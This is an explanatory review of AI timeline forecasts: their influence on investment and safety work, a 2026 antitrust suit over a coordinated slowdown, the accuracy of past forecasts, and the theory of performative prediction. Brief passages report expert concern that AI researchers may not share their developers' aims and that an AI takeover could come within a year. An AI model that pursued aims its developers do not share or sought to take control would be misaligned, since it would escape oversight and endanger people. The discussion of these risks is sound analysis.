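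The clearest example of a forecast changing a decision is investment in the fund that Aschenbrenner started and named after his essays. Its backers invested based on his view of the future, and by mid-2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. However, a fund that buys existing shares doesn't build anything itself, and the largest technology companies had already decided to spend heavily on data centres.

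Research priorities have changed too, at least in the organisations that publish the dates. OpenAI says it organises its research around its two deadlines. METR has extended its tasks as models outgrew them. Anthropic's safety policy now includes a threshold for the pace of progress, which the company meets when AI plausibly doubles the rate at which its models improve. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, though the company has said only that it "may imminently meet" it. The policy has the advantage of depending on a measured rate rather than a forecast date, so nobody has to agree on the year.

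The evidence on safety funding and careers is mostly anecdotal. People who work on AI safety describe colleagues who drop slow projects for quicker ones because they expect AGI soon. This can be a mistake even if the forecast is right. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of arriving in two years and a 40% chance of arriving in six, and that safety work counts only if it is done before AGI arrives. A quick project produces 2 units of useful work a year, while a slow one produces nothing for three years and then 10 units a year. Someone who plans for the median date of two years will choose the quick project, because it produces 4 units by then and the slow one produces none. But averaged over both possibilities, the quick project produces 7.2 units and the slow one 12.

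### Do early dates start a race or buy time to prepare?

A company that expects AGI in 2045 loses little by spending six months on extra safety tests. If it expects AGI next year and its closest rival is seven months behind (roughly the AI Futures Project's estimate of China's lag), the same tests use up nearly all of its lead. Caution is therefore a greater competitive disadvantage when AGI is expected soon, and a forecast of early AGI that frightens two governments could hasten its arrival. Japan's Fifth Generation project had this kind of effect in 1983, when an announcement alone helped to increase American spending.

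An early date leads to a race only if people also believe that coming first is worth a great deal and that rivals will not stop. Aschenbrenner believed both. Lifland and colleagues now hold dates as early as Aschenbrenner's but reject the belief that coming first is worth a great deal. They think that no company is on track to make a superhuman AI researcher share its developers' aims, so the winner would gain a machine it could not trust, and that China could probably steal the method. They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, also called for a pause in November and saw a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months.

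The case for publishing early dates is that preparation takes time. Sarma and colleagues want governments to decide in advance what evidence would make them change their plans. Their examples of such evidence are AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own and AI that automates more than half of AI research. By Redwood's figures, AI has probably already met the software condition for projects whose results are easy to check.

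Preparation can be worthwhile even if the date is probably wrong. If a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent a $50 billion loss if AGI arrived by 2028, it is worth taking as long as the chance of AGI by then is above 2%. Better security at AI companies may well be worthwhile even at such low odds. A long pause would delay the benefits of AI for everyone, so justifying one requires either much more confidence in the date or a very large estimate of the harm. Much of the useful preparation therefore does not depend on the year or two that forecasters argue over.

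Critics also charge that company leaders announce early dates because they profit from them. Early dates do help companies raise money and recruit staff, and Anthropic made its statement about accelerating progress in the filing for its stock market listing. Sarma and colleagues recommend, for much the same reason, that forecasters be independent of the organisations they make predictions about. But forecasters outside the companies have reached similar dates, which the profit motive doesn't explain. Early dates also have disadvantages for a company, since they invite regulation and give critics something to quote if the prediction fails. The incentive is a good reason to discount what executives say, but it doesn't show that the dates are false.

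### The lawsuit over slowing down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing down so that safety work could catch up. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied publicly the same day that they agreed. Six days later four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. They argue that rivals who agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition are giving customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

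Amodei had anticipated the problem, and his essay asked the US government to mediate between the companies or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety rules but did not think the companies had to wait for an exemption before starting. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs object to a private arrangement but not to AI companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

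The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement. Rivals may make the same choice separately, and four executives who praise an idea on the same day have not necessarily promised one another anything. If a court finds an agreement, the companies can't count on safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the argument that competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

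American chipmakers had legal protection for their research consortium, but they were cooperating to bring out better products sooner, which antitrust law is supposed to encourage. A deliberate slowdown in AI gives subscribers worse products for a while to lower the risk to everybody, including people who have never used a chatbot. Antitrust law has no obvious way to count the benefit to people who aren't subscribers.

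The same difficulty applies to the common limits on loss that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November. A company that adopts a limit independently is probably safe from a lawsuit, but it has no assurance that its rivals will do the same. A binding promise between the companies would solve that problem, but it would also be the agreement that the plaintiffs need to prove. A law imposing the same limit on every developer would avoid both problems within the United States, but it would not resolve the competition with China.

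## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

Nobody can yet score the forecasts that put human-level AI in 2027 or 2028, but people have been predicting AI for more than seventy years, and many of their dates have passed. The early dates were decades too soon. Since about 2022, most forecasters have underestimated what AI can do, though they have been right so far to expect little effect on the economy.

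### From 1958 to 2012

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Chess took 39 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1996 a program settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question from the 1930s, though its importance is debatable. So Simon and Newell were right that machines could do these things, but it took nearly four times as long as they predicted.

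In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. That looks suspicious, because a date about twenty years away is close enough to interest people, but the predictor may have retired by the time anyone can check it. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts'.

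Armstrong and Sotala's comparison with experts was mistaken because the spreadsheet column they used to identify experts recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts pointed this out in 2016, and they agreed. The predicted dates still clustered after the correction, but this may partly reflect who publishes dates, since someone who thinks human-level AI is 200 years away has little reason to write an article about it.

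If people always say "twenty years", the date they predict should get one year later every year. Researchers can test this by asking the same question repeatedly.

### What AI researchers expected

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest surveys of this kind. In October 2023 the team got answers from 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, 15% of those it had contacted. Each respondent gave three years with a probability for each, such as a 10% chance by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2090. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table gives the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

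| Survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Years ahead | Machines can fully automate every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI that can do every task hardly moved in six years, then came 13 years closer in little more than one, after the launch of ChatGPT. Sarma and colleagues leave open whether this was a real response to evidence or the old habit of placing AI within the range of years that Armstrong and Sotala found, because the latest forecast, 24 years, falls inside that range. The earlier surveys' forecasts of 45 and 38 years are evidence against habit, since they are well outside it.

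In 2023, respondents put the automation of all occupations 69 years later than the date when machines could do every task better and more cheaply. This gap is very hard to defend, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Slow adoption can't explain the gap if respondents followed the instructions, which told them to consider what would be feasible, not what companies would do. One possible cause is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well choose a later date. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for the gap.

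The researchers tested another effect of wording. They asked a random half of the respondents to name the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. They asked the other half for the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that beat people at every task, the answers reached a 50% chance after 17 years in the first group and after 34 years in the second.

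This 17-year gap is larger than the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift is still informative, because both surveys used the same mixture of wordings, but a planner can learn very little from the year 2047 alone. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would overtake people, and Grace and colleagues themselves warn that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting.

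Researchers have sometimes done better on narrower questions. In the 2016 survey, 352 respondents forecast dates for 32 specific milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that, overall, they had got the pace "just right" up to early 2023. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave later dates for 15 of the 18 individual tasks that had also appeared in 2016, even though the date by which they expected AI to be able to do every task had moved 14 years earlier.

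### The open problems in mathematics

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers took part in a survey that asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI announced that it had used AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow (Kahn, *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges*, 2026). By October, Todd writes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

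Survey respondents in 2023 expected AI to settle a long-standing question in mathematics later than most other milestones, and 20 years after it wrote a bestselling novel.

People who followed AI more closely did only somewhat better. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, collects new forecasts every month from 339 experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gives a 60% chance that AI will solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially to solve one, by 2040. The early solution doesn't contradict that forecast, but an expert who spread the 60% evenly over 15 years would have given each year only about a 4% chance.

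Todd, a writer on AI who also joined the panel, had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027 and calls that estimate "woefully off". Tests of AI in mathematics use problems with known answers, and Todd had reasonably expected a wide gap between solving those and having a new idea. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted something like the actual outcome, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

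After AI achieves something, people easily forget how unlikely it had seemed. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have named AI solving Millennium problems as a sign that it was time to panic. He complains that people now say nobody ever doubted it, and then name some further feat that would really change their minds. This is a good reason to prefer forecasts written down with a date and a number, whatever their faults.

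### Scores from forecasting contests

In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate technology, weapons and other matters. By 2025, the answers to 38 were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
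|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results were closely related, because language models improved faster than people expected and this raised the scores on all four at once. The table therefore shows something closer to one big mistake than to four separate ones, so it is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it looks. If the results had been unrelated, the superforecasters' numbers would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' numbers about 1 in 500.

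Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the typical individual in either group did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Accuracy on these short-range questions had no clear link to beliefs about the long-run risk of catastrophe, so scores from 2025 help little in deciding whose forecasts about 2050 to trust.

Participants in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus also underestimated progress on AI tests, even though they could win money for accuracy, according to an analysis by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

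One-year forecasts have been much more accurate. Around the start of 2025, volunteers predicted in an online survey what the state of AI would be at the end of the year. The table shows their median forecasts for four benchmarks, or standard tests, as reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Benchmark | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
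|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 88% | 81% |

The volunteers' forecasts were almost exactly right for mathematics, too low for hacking and too high for software repair. The volunteers also underestimated the AI companies' total revenue by a factor of about two. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that they overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

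### What LEAP's members expected

LEAP should eventually provide the best record, because the same people answer repeatedly. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, participants forecast the longest time horizon, at 80% reliability, that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

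In their longer forecast, the experts gave an even chance that AI would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030. The superforecasters' date was 2028, and the public's was 2037. Growing from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in about eight months means doubling every seven months, but growing from 3.4 to 8 between the end of 2026 and some time in 2030 means doubling only about every two and a half to three years. The median expert apparently expected the trend to slow sharply within months, although METR's data showed no sign of this.

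Most experts on the panel also expect AGI. LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every desk-based occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The widely repeated median date of 2050 assumes that this happens, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly half of 80%, or 40%. The same calculation gives 60% by 2065, so the date with an even chance lies between 2050 and 2065.

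LEAP's organisers asked people to predict what the panel would later say about whether progress had been fast, rather than how likely fast progress was, but their report presented the answers as plain probabilities. A member who is 90% sure that progress will be fast, but expects only 60% of the panel to recognise it, would answer about 54%, and a reader would take this for real doubt. According to the forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the organisers corrected the wording but maintained that their main findings still stood.

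LEAP members have raised their estimates of AI's effects. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked them how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, whose forecasts had been further behind on AI in the 2022 tournament, moved more, as one would hope if people learn from their mistakes.

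### Todd's review

In October 2026 Todd compared the forecasts of the previous 18 months with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

| Forecast | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September |
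| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI helps with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion a year by July |

Todd was more optimistic than most people about AI progress on LiveCodeBench Pro and FrontierMath. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* shows low median forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro and wide disagreement among LEAP members. On FrontierMath, Todd did not expect a score of 97% until 2030. Todd did better on time horizons, forecasting six hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2026, which looked on track in October. A forecast that the leading AI companies would earn $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

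This scorecard warrants caution. Todd had argued in print in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, writes a newsletter on the subject, and chose which forecasts to include. The review also covers a short period of unusually fast progress, and, as in the 2022 tournament, one surprise explains several of the misses. On the other hand, most of the numbers are easy to check, and they show that Todd forecast poorly. Of Todd's five formal forecasts, three fell within the stated ranges and two were much too slow.

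The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own predictions. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The 48% hit rate means little unless we know how likely each prediction seemed when the report made it, because a forecaster could score 95% by making only safe predictions that are of no use to anyone.

### How *AI 2027* has done so far

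The AI Futures Project has compared actual AI progress with the numerical predictions in its scenario *AI 2027*. In February 2026, it estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

The grade depends a good deal on how it is calculated. The February figure averages over categories of prediction, such as revenue and benchmarks. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, because 7 of the 15 were about compute, which had grown mostly on schedule. Progress on time horizons was 104% of the pace in one version of the authors' model but 66% of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. The authors also dropped some older predictions from the August grading, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where the scenario had been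 furthest ahead of events, and some of the compute predictions. It isn't obvious whether this raised or lowered the overall score.

The scenario's individual predictions missed in both directions. It had AI going from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. Revenue exceeded the forecast. Todd notes that the scenario put the largest AI company's annual revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

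*AI 2027* was less accurate about how people would respond. In its scenario, the Chinese government brings the country's AI companies together by mid-2026 and makes computing power a priority. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* finds no sign of this, and says the biggest predictive error was about public attention to AI. The leading American companies were also perhaps two months apart at most at the end of 2025, compared with three to nine months in the scenario.

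If AI advanced at 75% of the scenario's pace, it would automate coding by mid-2027, about half a year later than in the scenario. At 60%, it would do so in early 2028. Either error would be much smaller than the 28 years by which the researchers surveyed in December 2024 were wrong about mathematics. But no result up to late 2026 tests the scenario's second half, in which automated research quickly leads to superintelligence.

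The team's later forecasts will be harder to grade. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave an 80% chance that it would happen between June 2027 and October 2070. Little that happens in the next few years could show that range to be wrong, though it may be an honest statement of uncertainty.

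### What kind of mistake it was

Simon and Newell predicted the right things but expected them much too soon. Leaders of AI companies have made a milder version of the same mistake. Todd finds that things they expected in six months usually took between six and 18 months, so a reader could have corrected for their optimism by multiplying each predicted time by up to three. This kind of correction works only if the forecaster's error is fairly steady, and Simon and Newell's readers had no earlier predictions to estimate it from.

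Most of the misses since 2022 came from assuming the wrong rate of progress. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster pace continued. The error from such a choice grows quickly with the length of the forecast. If time horizons double every seven months, they grow 3.3-fold in one year and 35-fold in three. If they double every four months, they grow 8-fold in one year and 512-fold in three. A forecaster who uses the slower rate when the faster one is correct will be too low by a factor of 2.4 after one year, which could be mistaken for bad luck, and by a factor of more than 14 after three. The smaller error over one year may be why the volunteers did so well on their one-year forecasts.

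Todd also admits to reading benchmark scores on the wrong scale. If a score rises from 5% to 10% in six months, adding five points every six months gives a forecast of 20% a year later, while doubling every six months gives 40%. Doubling has usually been more accurate at low scores, but it has to fail near the top because no score can pass 100%.

Forecasts that extend the latest trend can fail because rates of progress can fall as well as rise. The simple trend rule did well in the 2022 tournament partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly. In 2016, the same rule would have wrongly predicted that driverless cars would match human drivers by early 2020.

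Treating what AI can do as a measure of what people do with it is a separate mistake. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. This can be consistent with very fast progress, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose AI could do half of the tasks in an industry, a fifth of the companies use it, and those companies use it for a third of the tasks it could do. It then does about 3% of the industry's tasks. If it halves the time those tasks take, the industry saves less than 2% of its labour. A better model that could do every task would only double the saving, unless more companies adopted it or found more uses for it.

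Revenue can mislead in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue of $100 billion a year exceeded nearly every forecast, but it equals only about 0.3% of American GDP, and some of it comes from abroad.

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about technologies that depend on building plants and finding customers. The experts expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they captured 10,000. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50. AI software may spread faster because it doesn't need a new plant in each place it is used, but companies still have to reorganise their work around it.

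The correct forecasts about GDP and jobs are only weak evidence that anyone understands how quickly AI will affect them. Someone who wrongly thought in 2024 that AI was about to stop improving would also have correctly predicted no effect by 2026.

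## How to tell whether a timeline helped or distorted

Forecasting contests score a predicted date as if publishing it had no effect on what happened. That is reasonable for next month's benchmark scores, which most forecasters can hardly influence, but much less so for a technology whose arrival date depends on how many companies believe in it.

### Why accuracy alone cannot settle it

Suppose a technology arrives in a + b × f years, where f is the published forecast in years, a is 8 and b is 0.5. The technology then needs eight years of work even if everyone thinks it is imminent, and each extra year in the forecast delays it by six months because companies order equipment later.

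| Published forecast | Technology arrives after | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10.5 years | 5.5 years late |
| 10 years | 13 years | 3 years late |
| 16 years | 16 years | None |
| 20 years | 18 years | 2 years early |

Only a forecast of 16 years comes true, but it brings the technology three years later than a forecast of 10 would. Judging forecasts only by accuracy would therefore favor one that delayed the technology. The feedback also makes the other forecasts miss by less than their distance from 16. A forecast of 10 is six years short of 16 but misses by only three, because the technology then arrives in year 13.

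When b is close to 1 and a is close to 0, as with Merton's bank, almost any forecast confirms itself. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.98, forecasts of 5, 10 and 20 years lead to the technology arriving after 5.1, 10 and 19.8 years. Even someone who picked the number at random would look like an excellent forecaster.

If b is negative, forecasting an earlier arrival delays the technology. For example, news that a technology is close might lead buyers to put off their orders, or residents to fight the data centres it needs. Three quite different versions of the formula give the same result when the published forecast is 10 years.

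| Effect of an earlier date | a | b | Result of forecasting 10 | Result of forecasting 5 | Forecast that comes true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds the technology up | 8 | 0.5 | 13 | 10.5 | 16 |
| None | 13 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Slows it down | 18 | −0.5 | 13 | 15.5 | 12 |

Someone who knows only that the forecast was 10 and the result was 13 cannot tell which version is true. They also cannot tell whether a bolder forecast would have helped, which is usually what a government or an investor wants to know.

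### Can a public forecast come true?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the behaviour it was meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the reply in *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because nobody hears them, and asked whether a public prediction could allow for its own effect and still come true. Herbert Simon, who later made the ten-year prediction about computer chess, asked the same question, also in 1954, about election polls, which may draw some voters to the likely winner and others to the loser.

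They answered yes, provided the outcome stays within limits, as a vote share does between 0 and 100%, and responds smoothly to the forecast. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, the diagonal marks the points where the two are equal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, and the forecast comes true where it does. In the first table, that point is 16.

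Knowing that such a forecast exists does little to help a forecaster find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would need to know people's full response, including how far they will believe the forecast, and that the right number is different for every degree of belief. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

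The response to a forecast may also change abruptly at a threshold. Suppose a government will pause AI development for five years if the official forecast puts AGI less than ten years away, and that AGI would take nine years without a pause. Then no forecast can come true, because any forecast below ten years leads to arrival after 14 years, and any forecast of ten or more leads to arrival after nine.

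*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that even with jumps like this, a forecaster can be right on average by choosing between forecasts at random. In the example, the forecaster would publish "just under ten" one time in five and "ten" otherwise, so the average forecast and the average arrival would both be ten. Perdomo has in mind cases such as schools, where counsellors give extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of success is below some threshold, and where there are hundreds of pupils to average over. The method is no use for forecasting AGI, because AGI will arrive at most once.

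Palacio-Vera also distinguishes "trackers" from "hermits". Trackers do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. Hermits do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a public prediction can come true even when nobody could have made a correct private one. The forecaster's main problem is then to be believed, but when there are many hermits, it is to understand the system.

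The three chip suppliers, who needed one another's products, were trackers. Many of the long-distance carriers also behaved like trackers, even though they competed for the same customers and so had good reason to be hermits.

### A forecast that proves right and one that does good

In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues founded a branch of machine learning, called "performative prediction", that studies this feedback. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a forecaster can reduce errors by learning (getting better at predicting the world as it is) or by steering (pushing the world towards a state that is easier to predict). A video site does some of both when it predicts you will like a film and therefore puts it at the top of the page.

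A forecast is stable if the results it produces give no reason to change it, and optimal if no other forecast would have had a smaller error once people had reacted. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) warns that stable forecasts can be far from optimal. Most forecasters who correct their mistakes are moving toward a stable forecast.

Suppose an industry plans one generation of a product after another, and the formula with a = 8 and b = 0.5 applies to each, so a generation takes 8 years plus half the forecast. The committee forecasts 10 years for the first generation, which takes 13. It then uses each result as its next forecast, so the second generation takes 14.5 years, the third takes 15.25, and so on towards 16. Because the forecasts get more accurate each time, the committee would seem to its own members to be learning from experience, even though each generation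 takes longer than the last.

Perdomo gives an extreme example, adapted here to a trade association that publishes the chance that each new technical standard will succeed. Suppose the true chance ends up one percentage point higher than the published figure if that figure is 50% or less, and one point lower otherwise. The association could publish 50% for half the standards and slightly above 50% for the rest. About half of all the standards would succeed, so its forecasts would be almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that events it calls 50% likely happen about half the time. But nobody could use the forecasts to choose which standards to back, and their average squared error would be 0.25, the largest possible here. If the association published 100% every time, 99% of the standards would succeed and the error would fall to 0.01.

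The error would also be 0.01 if it published 0% every time, and then only 1% of the standards would succeed. So the two most accurate policies score the same, but the industry gets nearly every standard under one and almost none under the other. Somebody has to choose between them by judging which outcome is better.

Sometimes it is better for a forecast to turn out wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, gives the example of a doctor who predicts a patient's disease in order to prevent it. Similarly, a forecast of a dangerous AI accident in 2028 would be most useful if it led to precautions that prevented the accident.

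### Testing accuracy on the past

Researchers usually test how far to trust a trend by forecasting from only the earlier data, then comparing the forecasts with what happened. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies, making forecasts from each point in a technology's history.

Technologies improve at very different rates, but each one's rate tends to persist. Allowing for inflation, the price of solar panels fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. The price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years, and the price of American nuclear electricity roughly doubled or tripled. For several decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three, though extrapolating from past costs would have given them reason to expect higher ones.

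In Farmer and Lafond's model, each year's cost is last year's cost, changed by a steady trend and a random shock. The effect of each shock is permanent, so a bad year shifts all later costs. Forecasters also estimate the trend from a short record, and a small mistake in the yearly rate adds up over the years they forecast. In the simplest version, if the typical yearly shock is K and the record contains m yearly changes, the typical error t years ahead is K × √(t + t²/m), measured on a logarithmic scale.

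For example, take a technology whose cost has been falling by 10% a year, with typical shocks of 10% and a record of 15 yearly changes. If it costs 100 today, the forecasts look like this.

| Years ahead | Forecast cost | Range that should contain the result about two times in three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 81 to 100 |
| 10 | 35 | 23 to 52 |
| 20 | 12 | 6 to 24 |

A company that needs the cost to reach 35 should therefore plan on ten years, give or take about four. A roadmap that prints a single year leaves out this range, and Farmer and Lafond call such forecasts dangerous when people take them too seriously. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes another test, in which the square root of the logarithmic error rose by about 2.5% for each additional year ahead being forecast, so the error itself grew at an increasing rate.

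These tests are private predictions in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense, since nobody in 1980 could read a forecast that researchers reconstructed in 2015. They show how well a trend can predict when that particular forecast cannot affect the outcome. Farmer and Lafond also note that many products unrelated to computing have improved exponentially, though usually more slowly than chips. Most of them probably had nothing like the chip industry's roadmaps, so steady exponential progress alone is not evidence that a roadmap influenced it.

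A forecast's accuracy doesn't show why a trend continues, however. Moore's law, in its general form, ties falling costs to time, while Wright's law ties them to experience, with cost falling by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. According to Farmer and Lafond, Nagy and colleagues found in 2013 that the two laws roughly tied for first among the forecasting rules they tested. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Agreement between them therefore adds little confidence, and the same may be true of agreement between AI forecasts that use the same data.

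Past data fit both laws about equally well, but the laws differ on whether a published timeline can make cost fall faster. Suppose cost falls 20% with each doubling of production, and production doubles every two years, so cost falls about 11% a year. An optimistic forecast then brings in enough orders to double production every year. If Wright's law is right, cost now falls 20% a year, and the forecast has helped to fulfil itself. If cost depends on time instead, it still falls about 11% a year, despite the extra orders.

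Judging whether a timeline helped or distorted requires something measurable. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, recall that in 1995 a leading AI textbook plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. The extended line passed Kasparov's level in 1997, the year he lost to Deep Blue. Simon and Newell had no such record to extend for their 1958 prediction, and neither does anyone forecasting "human-level AI" today. A scenario, such as the one for data centres that Greenstein defended against careless readers, can be scored only if its assumptions came true.

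### Testing for an effect

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats publishing a prediction as an intervention, like giving a patient a drug, and cites the property site Zillow, whose house price estimates affect sale prices. Judging a timeline's effect then means asking what would have happened with the same technology but a different published date.

A timeline's effect is hard to judge because good forecasters and good investors look at the same facts. If a laboratory finds a better way to make transistors, forecasters will bring their dates forward and companies will spend more, even if the companies never read a forecast. Forecasts and spending will then move together without either causing the other.

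The influence of a false timeline is often easier to detect than that of an accurate one, because readers of an accurate timeline might have done the same thing without it. Internet traffic was not doubling every 100 days in 1999, so real growth cannot explain why anybody planned for that rate. The 2020 scaling paper gave wrong advice about how much data to use, and it is hard to see why so many companies would have made the same mistake independently.

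The simplest check is whether the forecast came before the decision it is said to have influenced, and this rules out many claims. Intel chose a two-year cycle in 1989, so SEMATECH's 1992 plan cannot have been the reason. But a decision that follows a forecast and cites it may still not depend on it, since people often look for a respectable source to justify what they already want to do. If a budget changed between two drafts and the forecast was published in between, that is better evidence of influence than a citation.

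A comparison group helps separate a forecast's effect from other causes. Suppose a roadmap includes the products of twelve companies, and their research spending rises from 100 to 150 over the next three years, while spending at twelve similar companies outside the roadmap rises from 100 to 130. The roadmap then seems to account for 20 of the 50-point increase, and the rest is probably due to cheap credit or a growing market. Even the 20 may be too high, because the companies in the roadmap could have hired engineers away from the others, reducing the others' spending. Flamm made a similar comparison using diodes and power transistors, which did not need the newest manufacturing.

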